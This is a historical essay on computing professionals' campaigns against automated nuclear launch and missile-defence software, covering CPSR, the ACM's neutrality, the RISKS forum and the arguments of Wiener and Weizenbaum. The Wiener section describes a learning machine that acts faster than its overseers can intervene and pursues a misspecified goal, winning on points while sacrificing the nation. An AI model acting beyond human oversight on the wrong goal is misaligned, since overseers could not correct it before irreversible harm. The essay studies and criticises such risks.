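# Early computing professionals' campaigns against automated nuclear and military decisions

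## Launch decisions, warning time and how norms spread

From the late 1960s until the end of the Cold War, groups of computing professionals in the United States, West Germany and Britain argued against trusting computers with decisions about nuclear launch and battle. Protests had begun by 1969, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main US professional society for computing, declined to take sides. The best-known group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (Xerox PARC) in California and dissolved in 2013. Its members opposed launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before it lands. They also opposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon research programme in artificial intelligence and microelectronics for military use, and doubted that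 anyone could write dependable software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed defence against ballistic missiles.

Much of the dispute starts with how a warning travels from a sensor to someone who can order a launch, and how many minutes that person then has to decide.

### From the satellite to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators who looked into the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, describes a system of sensors, computers that processed and relayed the data, and command posts where officers judged what the data meant. Infrared satellites detected a launch first, from the heat of the rocket motor, and ground radars then had to find the missile in flight. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, an event that fooled the satellites would probably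 not fool the radars. The computer scientist Alan Borning was otherwise a critic of the system, but in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) he judged simultaneous false alerts from both very unlikely in normal times.

Four command posts monitored the warning data. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, did most of the analysis. The others were the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newer radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. All other sensors sent data only to NORAD, so the other posts depended on NORAD's computers to pass it on. When something threatening or ambiguous appeared, the posts began a conference, which could escalate through three levels.

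| Conference | Who took part | How often, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine; 147 on possible threats to North America |
| Threat Assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile Attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Never |

There were about seven routine conferences a day. Satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also react to other heat in the atmosphere and on the ground, so people had to sort the signals. At the end of a Missile Display Conference, NORAD's commander judged whether a threat existed. If one might, a Threat Assessment Conference followed, and its members could start protecting their forces. Two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences were triggered by false data inside the computer system, and the other two by real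 events, a rocket body in a decaying orbit and a Soviet submarine exercise.

Hart and Goldwater were reassured by the people in this chain. They wrote that the country depended on computers but "we are not controlled by them", because only trained personnel could order a response. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make or approve the decision before the system acts. In a 1980 memorandum, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that short flight times made a semi-automated warning system necessary. The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, has posted the memorandum. Borning saw the short flight times as a problem, because people had less chance to check the computers' output as the amount of data grew and the time available shrank.

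An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, by Borning's figures, and the early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect one within 15 minutes of launch. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). Submarines could fire from much closer, and a radar network that watched for their missiles in the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes. Soviet leaders would have had 12 minutes or less against the Pershing II, an American missile that NATO stationed in Western Europe in the 1980s, although analysts disagreed about whether it could reach the command centres around Moscow.

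Detection, conferences, the president's decision and the transmission of the order all had to fit into that time. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. A 1981 Pentagon report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), considered a harder case, in which the first attacks on command posts and communications came 3.5 minutes after a submarine's missile broke the surface. It found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough.

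The sequence has changed little since. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, reports that experts still estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and that land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after their crews receive the order. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. Only the president may give the order, and may do so before radar has confirmed what the satellites detected or wait until the attack lands.

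### Firing before impact or after it

Riding out an attack means retaliating only after actual detonations have confirmed it. Launch on warning means launching missiles before any enemy warhead has exploded. The meaning of "launch under attack" varies. The National Security Archive notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it exactly as they defined launch on warning, as a launch after warning and "prior to first impact". Steinbruner (1984), in *Launch under Attack*, used it the same way. Other writers kept the term for a launch that waits for firmer evidence, which by Borning's account could be either reports of a detonation or agreement among several sensors.

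Planners wanted the option of launching on warning because missiles had become accurate enough to destroy silos, whose concrete protects them only if a warhead lands some way off. Accuracy is usually measured by circular error probable, the radius within which half the warheads should fall. Borning gave 1,300 metres for the old American Titan II, 280 for the Minuteman III and about 30 for the Pershing II. Soviet missiles had improved too, from about 1,400 metres to 350. Each side could therefore fear losing its land-based missiles in a single strike, but if it launched them on warning, the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos. Submarines at sea did not face this danger. US doctrine nevertheless required land-based missiles, submarines and bombers each to be able to retaliate, and the Soviet Union kept a larger share of its weapons on land.

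Deterrence was another argument for launch on warning. Before he became defense secretary, Brown argued that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". As early as 1960, doubters inside the government pointed out that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could decide within minutes but objected that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The US war plan nevertheless included the option by October 1979. Officials under Presidents Ford and Reagan preferred to keep Moscow unsure whether they would use it, as the National Security Archive's documents show, and this ambiguity also left critics at home unsure.

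### A profession that lived on military money

Computing professionals could speak about these systems with some authority because many of them had worked on their predecessors. Severo Ornstein, a co-founder of CPSR, worked on SAGE, a computerised air defence system, early in his career. Military funding dominated American computer science and electrical engineering throughout the period, as Finn and DuPont point out in their history of CPSR, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020). Through the 1980s Lockheed's missile and space company employed 24,000 people in Silicon Valley, nearly twice as many as Intel.

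The same money made it risky to object. Engineers on defence contracts who joined an activist group could lose their security clearances, and some CPSR members lost professional opportunities. Researchers at Xerox PARC were partly protected because they could work on computing without pressure to apply to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Early members told Finn and DuPont that managers there neither supported their activism nor threatened them over it. This probably helps explain why the mailing list started at PARC. Programmers and researchers were also safer than workers in Silicon Valley's chip plants, whose employers fired union organisers.

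### Reliability, principle and delegation

Members of CPSR debated whether to say that military uses of computing were wrong or to raise only technical objections. The two positions rest on different arguments, which need different replies.

The reliability argument is that computers should not take a decision because nobody can trust them to take it well enough. In October 1960, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty after a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. No one had thought of the moon when writing the specification, the statement of what a program should do in each circumstance its designers foresaw. Borning concluded from such failures that a mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification but cannot reveal what the specification left out. Only long use under real conditions can do that, and for a system that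 must work in a nuclear crisis, such use would mean living through many crises. Because this argument concerns only performance, someone who relied on it alone would have to accept a machine that proved more dependable than the officers it replaced.

The in-principle argument is that computers should not make launch decisions even if they could make them well. On this view, even a flawless program should not choose whether millions of people die, because a human being must answer for that choice. Better engineering therefore does not resolve the objection. People who argue this way need to explain what makes a decision one that only people should make, and which decisions qualify.

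The delegation argument rests on the legal principle that an official may not hand to a machine or a subordinate a power that the law gives to that office. In *Johnson v. Secretary of Defense*, which was before a federal court in San Francisco when Borning wrote, the plaintiff claimed that launch on warning left no time for a presidential decision and so unlawfully passed the president's powers to subordinates. This objection applies however competent the delegate is, and to a colonel as much as to a computer.

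### How a norm spreads

The campaigners asked governments and engineers to accept a rule of conduct. Political scientists call a shared rule like this a norm, which Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, defined as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A norm carries a judgement of right and wrong, so those who break it meet disapproval and tend to explain themselves. For example, when US officials gave reasons for keeping land mines in South Korea, they showed that they recognised a norm against mines even while breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore treated whether a norm exists and whether states obey it as separate questions.

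"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a life cycle of norms with three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. It was one of the first models of how norms change, and later research has moved beyond it, as Crowley-Vigneau, Baykov and Wohlforth (2023) note. The model remains useful because it separates the work of starting a norm from the process that spreads it.

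In the emergence stage, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a new standard. They name and dramatise a problem, and they have to challenge older norms that already have defenders. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigned for the treaty that protects medical staff and the wounded in war. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical personnel as spoils of war.

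Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to persuade people on this scale. Some build their own, as Dunant did. Others use a standing body such as the United Nations or the World Bank, whose structure and staff then affect which norms it will promote. An organisation provides information and access to important audiences, especially the media and decision makers. Private groups can rarely coerce a powerful state, so they have to convince it, and they usually need governments to take up the cause. A norm must usually also become part of international rules or organisations before it can spread widely, because written rules define what counts as a violation, although women's suffrage spread without this step.

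Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. By their count, women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty states, and some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel land mines reached sixty states in May 1997, and by their count 124 had joined the treaty by December.

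Which states adopt a norm matters as well as how many. Some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, so support for the land mine treaty from France and Britain, which produced mines, mattered more than support from a country that produced none. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Support need not be unanimous, since the norm spread even though the United States refused to support the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink called these hypotheses tentative and admitted that nobody had yet explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it. The threshold is a rough guide at best, because scholars locate it after the event and in a handful of successful cases.

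After the tipping point, states adopt the norm quickly and often without pressure from their own citizens, a stage called the norm cascade. Governments praise states that conform and censure those that do not, sometimes with sanctions, while campaigning organisations monitor compliance. Leaders adopt the norm to gain legitimacy, to belong or to be well regarded by others.

Internalisation is the last stage of the process, when people follow the norm without debating it. Few people now argue about whether women should vote, for example. Much of this happens through professions, because training teaches values as well as technique. Doctors learn to put life first, while soldiers learn to sacrifice it for certain ends. Finnemore and Sikkink expected policy to reflect professional norms more closely as more trained professionals staffed government departments and international bodies.

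Many norms never get that far. The research that Finnemore and Sikkink reviewed suggests that a norm is more likely to succeed if it is clear and specific, resembles one people already accept, and protects innocent people from bodily harm when few steps separate the cause from the injury. Campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, but a powerful temperance campaign by many of the same people failed to reach a tipping point. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, did not accept that a norm's content decides its fate. He argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, and that the ban was helped to last by their association with poison, which states had already prohibited.

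## Protests of 1969 and the professional society that declined to take sides

By 1958, Edmund Berkeley was trying to establish a norm of this kind among computing professionals. He was a former insurance actuary who had worked in Harvard's computing laboratory during the Second World War, and the ACM later honoured him as its founder. In his magazine, *Computers and Automation*, he argued that people who design and program computers are personally responsible for what others do with them, whatever their governments decide. Over the next 25 years, he and others tried several times to get the ACM to take up this principle.

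### The locksmith's duty to ask

In January 1958 Berkeley asked his readers what responsibility scientists bear for what they produce. About half of those who replied did not think it was their concern, as Longo (2013) recounts in *On the Procrustean Bed*, and he answered them with a parable. A stranger offers a locksmith a large fee to make a key for a safe, but will not say who owns it and insists on a blindfold for the journey. The locksmith agrees, reasoning that the stranger would otherwise hire someone else. After several years he opens the safe, and the stranger pays him and warns him to keep quiet. A few weeks later he reads in a newspaper that the safe held a mechanism for directing flying weapons, which can destroy any person or city in the world, and that the stranger now expects everyone to obey.

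Berkeley relied on the Nuremberg tribunal, which had judged a war of aggression to be the supreme international crime. By that standard the stranger was a criminal, and Berkeley thought the locksmith had a duty to find that out. The law already expects locksmiths to check that a customer is entitled to have a safe opened, and to check more carefully when the contents are more valuable. In Berkeley's view, an intercontinental missile with a hydrogen warhead needed three groups of locksmiths: the scientists who made the warhead, those who made the rocket motors and the computer scientists who made the guidance system.

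The parable is a good reply to the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, because a locksmith still has a duty to check the customer when a less careful locksmith is available. Its portrayal of the customer is weaker, because American engineers on military projects worked for their own elected government, which said it was deterring a war, and many of them would not have seen that government as the stranger in the parable. The parable also concerns who may build a weapon and does not address whether a computer may decide to fire one.

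In June 1958 Berkeley asked the ACM for a committee on the social responsibilities of computer people. By September it had four members, with Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania as chair. Gorn warned the others that many ACM members did government work and would disagree about which uses of computers were undesirable. His own reaction was that the association had "a purely scientific function". Berkeley replied that the ACM had members in Canada and England, so it had to consider people outside the United States. Arvid Jacobson, a mathematician at Wayne State University, thought the ACM belonged to its own country when nations were rivals, and he wanted to keep patriotism out of any resolution.

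The committee finished its report in November. Its members agreed that computer people cannot rightly ignore their social responsibilities, delegate them or avoid choosing when they conflict. They quoted William Pickering, the head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to illustrate an undesirable use of computers. Pickering expected that a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer would make the decision to destroy an enemy nation, and that anyone who called a halt to check the calculations would already be too late. He was describing a decision to launch, although Longo reads the example as a judgement against missile guidance systems. An ACM committee had therefore named automated launch as an undesirable use of computers more than twenty years before CPSR existed.

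The committee had also agreed that its task did not include recommending an official position. The ACM's governing Council put the report aside in December, saying it had not had time to study it. The following March, the Council accepted the report and kept the committee "on a stand-by basis".

### Bad policy and bad computing

The next campaign opposed an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would use radars, computers and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. In 1969 Congress was debating whether to keep deploying it. In *The Computer Aspects of a System for Anti-Ballistic Missiles* (1969), a letter to Berkeley's magazine, the programming textbook writer Daniel McCracken asked computer people to sign a statement that the system was "both bad national policy and bad computing". He also hoped to publish a technical paper if he could find people with the background to write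 it.

McCracken thought the ABM would escalate the arms race for no purpose and take money from more urgent problems, but he wanted the campaign to concentrate on the computers because other people were already making the other arguments. He added that he was not a pacifist and did not favour unilateral disarmament. He argued that the computer system would be too complex to do its job. It would have to cope with an attacker's manoeuvres, which no one could know in advance, and its builders could never test it under operating conditions. He compared it to an airline reservation system that its makers test for five years on invented data. Twenty real customers then arrive without warning, and the system must serve them all within seven seconds without a failure. McCracken thought the whole system, including radars and weapons, had to be at least 90 percent effective, and saw little point in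 building anything less.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had run the Pentagon's funding of computer research in the early 1960s, made a similar case that year in "Underestimates and Overexpectations", a chapter in a book of essays on the ABM. He pointed out that the builders of large software projects had regularly underestimated the work. He argued that such systems became dependable through long use and correction, which an ABM system would not get before the attack it was meant to stop.

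Both were making the reliability argument. It shows that nobody could know whether the system would work, not that it would fail. That was probably enough for McCracken's purpose, since a government that relied on the system would be risking cities. Computer professionals spoke out against missile defence in the late 1960s and again in the 1980s, according to *Who Speaks for Science?*, an R&D World report of a talk by the historian Rebecca Slayton. The argument applied both times, because no one can stage a nuclear war to test a missile defence system.

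The early replies to McCracken were strongly supportive, and a senator told him that 49 senators opposed deployment and 47 favoured it. He thought vigorous effort could pay off with a count that close. In August the Senate let deployment go ahead after the vice president broke a tie.

McCracken also answered colleagues who wanted to stay out of the debate. He did not see how they could avoid responsibility, because computers were central to the system and thousands of computer professionals would have to build it.

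### Computer People for Peace

Computer People for Peace, a national network of anti-war activists in the computer industry, objected to much more than one weapon. Histories differ on whether it began in 1968 or 1969, and The Outline's *Remembering the '70s activist group that tried to save us* puts its membership at about 200. The group published a newsletter, *Interrupt*, and in 1971 called activists to a large computer conference in Atlantic City to protest against corporate racism, automation's part in unemployment and the use of information systems for social control.

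The group also took up cases outside computing. It raised $100,000 in bail for Sundiata Acoli, a member of the Black Panthers, but the judge refused to release him. In 1971 it joined a lawsuit against surveillance by the New York police. The following year it told Congress that no one could design data banks safe enough to protect the public. It demanded that agencies stop sharing personal data with one another and that people have the power to correct or destroy records about themselves.

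The group had disbanded by 1974. It had taken on the war, race, unemployment, policing and privacy with about as many people as one department of a large company, and it had no single demand that an employer or a senator could accept or refuse. McCracken's campaign was much narrower and could in principle have won a vote. Still, Finn and DuPont list the group as an early influence on some members of CPSR.

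### Arguments inside the ACM

Meanwhile, the ACM was deciding whether to revive a committee on the social implications of computers. Robert Bigelow, a member from Massachusetts, organised a petition for it, and more than 100 people attended a meeting on the subject in Boston in May 1969. Many belonged to Computer Professionals for Peace, very likely the same group under an earlier name. Three days later the ACM Council voted by about 17 to 4 to ask for a working plan. The Council had agreed to study social questions, as the ACM had done once before, but not to take a position on any of them.

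Some members thought even this went too far, because they expected activists to use the committee. One proposed resolution combined warnings about privacy with what an opponent took to be attacks on the Vietnam War and the profit motive. In the July 1969 issue of *Computers and Automation*, William Harrison, who had worked in computing for twelve years, agreed that the profession should be heard on data banks and dishonest computer schools, but denied that computers gave it any standing on foreign policy. He wrote that a programmer at the State Department was probably no better qualified to comment on foreign policy than one of the department's electricians. He also objected to people using a professional body to lend prestige to their personal views.

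Berkeley accepted that knowing about computers does not make someone an expert in anything else, but he denied that this lack of expertise obliges anyone to stay silent. He recalled resigning from an insurance company where he worked in 1948, after a vice president told him that only the company's president could speak in public about future catastrophes, including whether nuclear weapons were right or wrong.

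Harrison's objection is a good argument against a resolution on Vietnam, but a much weaker one against McCracken's letter in the same issue. Whether a very large program will work the first time anyone uses it in earnest is a question about computing, and computer professionals knew more about it than the senators who were voting.

In August 1972 the ACM invited Berkeley to speak as its founder at its twenty-fifth anniversary dinner. Some members had asked the organisers to keep him off the programme. In less than seven minutes, he told people who worked on military uses of computers to quit their jobs and condemned the computer maker Honeywell by name for designing antipersonnel bombs. He also called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the ACM was not investigating whether uses of computers were good or evil. Grace Hopper, a programming pioneer who had worked with him at Harvard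 during the war, walked out during the speech, and several prominent members followed her. Eric Weiss, the toastmaster, later wrote that the ACM never publicly referred to the speech.

Weiss also noted that many of those who left worked for the companies and government agencies Berkeley had attacked, which is the difficulty Gorn had foreseen in 1958. If the association had taken Berkeley's side, it would have condemned the daily work of many of its members. CPSR later met similar reluctance elsewhere in the profession. Finn and DuPont report that by 1983 the organisers of a major conference for computer professionals had refused CPSR a booth.

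### What the Council granted in 1984

In the early 1980s, governments as well as activists were concerned about computer failures. In 1981, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each published a study warning that whole societies had become vulnerable to computer breakdowns. The ACM Council responded with a resolution on 8 October 1984.

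In it the Council acknowledged that computer systems fail and that nobody should take their reliability for granted. It listed weapons and defence systems, along with air traffic control and medical systems, among those on which lives depend. It also held that developers could reduce the risk to the public to a reasonable level, and that the public could insist on proper steps to ensure reliability before a system went into service.

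Kennedy (2025) argues in *The Boundaries of Responsibility* that the statement was meant to shore up confidence in computer systems and give the profession an ethos of concern for the people its work affected. He says it also rejected calls, made since the Vietnam War, for the ACM to take explicit political positions and speak out against military uses of computing.

The Council therefore accepted the premise of the reliability argument but left out the conclusion that the Council's critics drew from it. It did not name any system whose risk could not be reduced to a reasonable level, or any decision that people should make themselves. It also treated a missile system as the same kind of problem as hospital equipment, and so passed over McCracken's point that some systems cannot be tested safely. Hospital staff can run a new system beside the old one for a year and compare the results, but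 nobody can do this with a missile defence.

### A forum for failures

Some members of the Council wanted to go further and have the ACM declare the Strategic Defense Initiative too risky, but the rest would not agree (Garfinkel, *The Dean of Disaster*, 1993). As a compromise, the ACM's president, Adele Goldberg, asked Peter Neumann, a specialist in computer security and reliability at the research institute SRI International, to lead its Committee on Computers and Public Policy and start a public forum on the dangers of computer systems. Neumann took over the committee from McCracken, the organiser of the 1969 protest. In *Reflections on Computer-Related Risks* (2008), Neumann also remembers considerable debate in the Council about the ACM's role in such matters.

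The first issue of the forum, RISKS, went out by email on 1 August 1985 and opened with the Council's resolution. Readers sent in comments and reports of accidents and near misses, which Neumann edited into a digest. Anyone could contribute, but the RISKS Digest's ground rules were to avoid "overt political statements" and personal attacks. In the second issue, *RISKS-1.2*, Neumann (1985) told readers who found the discussion one-sided that they would have to supply the other side themselves. By 1993 he guessed that about 100,000 people read it.

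Contributors to RISKS still discussed weapons despite the rule against politics. Neumann's index to the first volume, *RISKS-1.46* (1986), lists items on the Strategic Defense Initiative in more than half of the first 45 issues. Most were about whether its software could work, but some were titled "Why I'm against even a reliable SDI" and "SDI, feasibility is irrelevant". One early reader wanted Neumann to send such arguments to an existing mailing list on arms control and concentrate on serious hardware and software failures. Neumann agreed that those failures were important but let some of the overlap with the other list continue.

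The forum also carried a direct reply to the idea that computing professionals should refuse such work. Martin Moore, a software analyst for a military contractor in Florida, had written most of the central software for a system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets when they stray towards populated areas. Its builders could not test it fully without blowing up a missile, and an error either way could be disastrous, yet Moore judged the risk of failure acceptably low. He expected that some system would eventually have life-and-death authority over the whole planet, whatever the critics achieved, and argued that if the best engineers refused to work on it, second-rate ones would build it.

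This is a better version of the locksmith's excuse, since Moore was worried about the quality of the work rather than about losing a fee. But his example only partly answers McCracken's objection. A stray rocket's possible paths follow from physics that engineers understand well, whereas an attacker can study a missile defence for years and deceive it with a manoeuvre its programmers did not think of.

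### The case for neutrality and its cost

A professional society has good reasons to stay out of disputes over weapons. Members join the ACM for its journals and conferences, and joining does not authorise it to speak for them about war. They also disagree about what their responsibility is. In the memo *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, John McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that part of it was to recognise the opportunities computers offer for improving society and help to realise them. In *The risks of not using some technology*, McCarthy (1985) objected to the premise of RISKS, arguing that the dangers of doing without a technology are just as real but take imagination to think of.

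A professional society can inform a debate without taking sides. At the height of the ABM debate, IEEE Spectrum (1969), the magazine of the electrical engineers' society, printed a report on the system with one article against it and another in favour, so that readers could compare the arguments. The ACM's RISKS forum did something similar for much longer and with many more contributors. Peter Denning, who was on the ACM Council when it approved the forum, wrote in the tenth-anniversary issue of the RISKS Digest (1995) that the Council had hoped to bring some order to a chaotic discussion and had feared that a few people would take it over, or that interest would die within a couple of years. Neither happened, and the forum built up a large public record of what goes wrong with computer systems. Engineers who would never have joined a peace group could read and contribute to it, and many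 of them would probably have stayed away if the ACM had founded it as a campaign.

The ACM's position was less neutral than it appeared. The critics' central claim was that no method then known could make some systems reliable enough. When the Council held that risks could be reduced to a reasonable level, it took the other side of a technical dispute it was well qualified to judge. It could have declined to comment on deterrence and Vietnam, as Harrison wanted, and still have stated that nobody could adequately test the software for a missile defence.

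A forum about failures is also of little use against systems that work as intended. In the anniversary issue a reader, Raymond Turney, pointed out that airlines, manufacturers and regulators all want to prevent crashes, so powerful people are working to eliminate faults in aircraft software. He was more worried about the loss of privacy, because it comes from computers doing roughly what their owners intend. When engineers make systems work better, they reduce the danger of a crash but make surveillance worse. Turney did not mention nuclear weapons, but his point applies to the in-principle argument against automated launch, which a forum for preventing failures does not address.

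## Weizenbaum's case that some decisions should not be given to computers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the best-known argument from principle in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He held that people ought not to give certain tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them. In 1960 another MIT professor, Norbert Wiener, had warned about automated war for different reasons. Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about speed and badly chosen goals.

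### Wiener on machines faster than their overseers

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the idea, comforting to many people, that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, so its makers can always step in. His counterexample was a checkers program that scored possible moves by weighting such things as the number of pieces and their mobility. It adjusted the weights after comparing the games it had won with those it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

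Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but they might do so only long after it had finished its task, when criticism was no longer useful. An off switch does not solve this problem, because operators who cannot keep pace with a machine's incoming data may not know when to turn it off. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position.

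Wiener thought that learning machines might well come to control the button in a nuclear war, and that simpler automatic devices were probably already in use. The makers of a learning machine would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation. When a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, he wrote, "we had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one people really want.

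His point about training anticipates McCracken's complaint that no one could test a missile defence under operating conditions. He also described how a machine can meet its specification perfectly and still cause disaster if the specification contains the wrong goal, a danger that testing against the specification would miss. A machine that had the right goal and worked slowly enough for people to supervise would have met his objections, but not Weizenbaum's.

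### Deciding, choosing and living a human life

Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's typed statements into questions. It matched patterns of words and understood nothing, yet people confided in it. He was more disturbed when the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues proposed to develop similar programs for treating patients, and expected one computer to handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum had assumed that a therapist must share in a patient's experience of a problem to help with it.

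Weizenbaum's argument depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which is also central to Just Tech's short guide to the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding is computation. Once someone has supplied a goal and rules for comparing options, a program can work out which option to take. Weizenbaum used the example of a program by Terry Winograd that moved imaginary blocks and could explain each move. Every explanation led back to an earlier step, until the program reported that it had acted because the user asked it to. People can also give a chain of reasons, but Weizenbaum held that theirs ends with "because I chose to".

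A determinist would object that human reasons don't end with "I chose to" either, since a person's choices are caused by upbringing and biology. The distinction between human and computer reasons still holds if it is about who must answer for an act rather than what caused it. A soldier who says "I chose to" accepts blame, but when a program follows an instruction, attention turns to whoever gave it.

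The second distinction, between judgment and calculation, gave the book its subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*. Calculation applies rules to things already expressed in symbols. Judgment can also take account of emotions and other things that have not been put into numbers, and it includes working out which considerations are relevant.

Weizenbaum then argued that much of what people use to make judgments comes from living a human life, with a body, a childhood and other people. He gave the example of the sentence "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?" A program might represent the invitation correctly, but he found it hard to see how it could recognise a shy young man's longing for love. He did not claim to have proved this impossible, and he set no upper limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some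 human concerns because it would acquire its knowledge through a different history from a human being's. An American judge, however clever and fair, would be out of place in a Japanese family court for the same reason.

Weizenbaum therefore concluded that the limits on using computers depend on what people ought to do, not on what computers can do. He stated this conclusion in two ways that do not quite agree. In one passage he wrote that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so people ought not yet to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That rule would lapse if someone learned how to make them wise. Elsewhere he wrote that computers might reach correct legal or psychiatric decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This second version is an objection in principle, and it needs much more support because it applies to every computer anyone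 will ever build.

Near the end of the book, Weizenbaum named two kinds of project that people should avoid or approach with the utmost caution. The first would use a computer to replace a human function that involves respect, understanding and love, and he thought the mere idea should disgust people. The second would have irreversible effects that nobody could entirely foresee, and would not meet a pressing need that people couldn't meet another way. Automated launch fits the second description better than the first, because a missile crew's job does not involve love and nobody can undo a launch.

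### Courts, hamlets and systems without authors

Weizenbaum took his legal example from McCarthy, who had asked in a debate what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy's answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity". He accepted that a computer could produce verdicts, but thought that a defendant should have a judge who shares the kind of life the court is judging.

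Weizenbaum's military examples came from the Vietnam War. Officers who did not know how their computers worked relied on them to select hamlets to bomb and to identify areas with enough enemy fighters to count as free-fire zones. The computers could use only machine-readable data, much of which came from other computers. When President Nixon bombed Cambodia in secret, the Pentagon's computers turned true reports of the strikes into false ones, and senior officials who felt privileged to read the secret reports believed them. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that they had become slaves to the computers.

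The Cambodian case supports a narrower conclusion than Weizenbaum drew from it. It is good evidence that officials are less likely to doubt a false report when it comes from a computer. But people ordered the deception, and a Senate committee could question them about it. The targeting systems are closer to his main concern, that a decision may have no identifiable person behind it.

Large programs grow over many years as different teams add to them, until nobody understands the whole. According to Weizenbaum, no one can then state the rules by which such a system reaches its decisions, and no one dares to change it much, because any large change might stop it working. He recalled that his father used to settle arguments by declaring "It is written!" Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He argued that the Pentagon's large computer systems had no authors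 in this sense, which left people with nothing to dispute and no one to hold responsible. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) argued that there is a strong relationship between how incomprehensible a system is and how far people are forced to trust it.

A government can make someone legally responsible for the system, such as the general who puts it into service. This would ensure that someone faces punishment after a disaster, but it would not help the general notice that the system was about to cause one.

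Weizenbaum also rejected the idea that society had no alternative to such systems. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) had described the standard essay on the subject, which lists the good that computers have done, often adding that the social order would have collapsed without them, before turning to a few problems. In the book, he answered that computers had arrived just in time to preserve institutions that would otherwise have had to change. Missile warning is a good example, although he did not develop it. Without fast computers, neither superpower could have considered launch on warning, and both would have had to protect their forces in some other way.

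Weizenbaum was just as critical of opponents of the war who confined themselves to technical proposals. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, recounts that some scientists wanted to stop the bombing of Vietnam but did not feel able to oppose it on moral grounds, so they suggested the widespread use of land mines instead. Computing professionals who argued only that the systems were unreliable took a similar risk.

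### McCarthy on cures and priests

McCarthy wrote a hostile review called *An Unreasonable Book*. Weizenbaum (1976) answered its charges one by one in *A Response to John McCarthy*. The quarrel was partly political. McCarthy traced the book's positions to the "new left", which Weizenbaum compared to calling an opponent a "commie". Nine years later, McCarthy argued with the software engineer David Parnas over missile defence.

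The more important disagreement was over psychotherapy. McCarthy observed that if nobody should do a task, a computer should not do it either, and Weizenbaum agreed. But both men thought psychotherapy was sometimes worth doing, so McCarthy saw no reason to object to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that a prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that treatment by machine would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, as he thought many surgeons had come to see everyone, and that the harm to human culture would outweigh the benefit.

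This reply is weaker than the book's conclusion. It depends on a claim about effects, that patients come to see themselves as objects, which researchers could test by interviewing patients. If patients did not see themselves that way, Weizenbaum would have to withdraw the objection or defend it with a claim that did not depend on effects. He admitted that others might disagree with his belief, and asked only that they first understand it.

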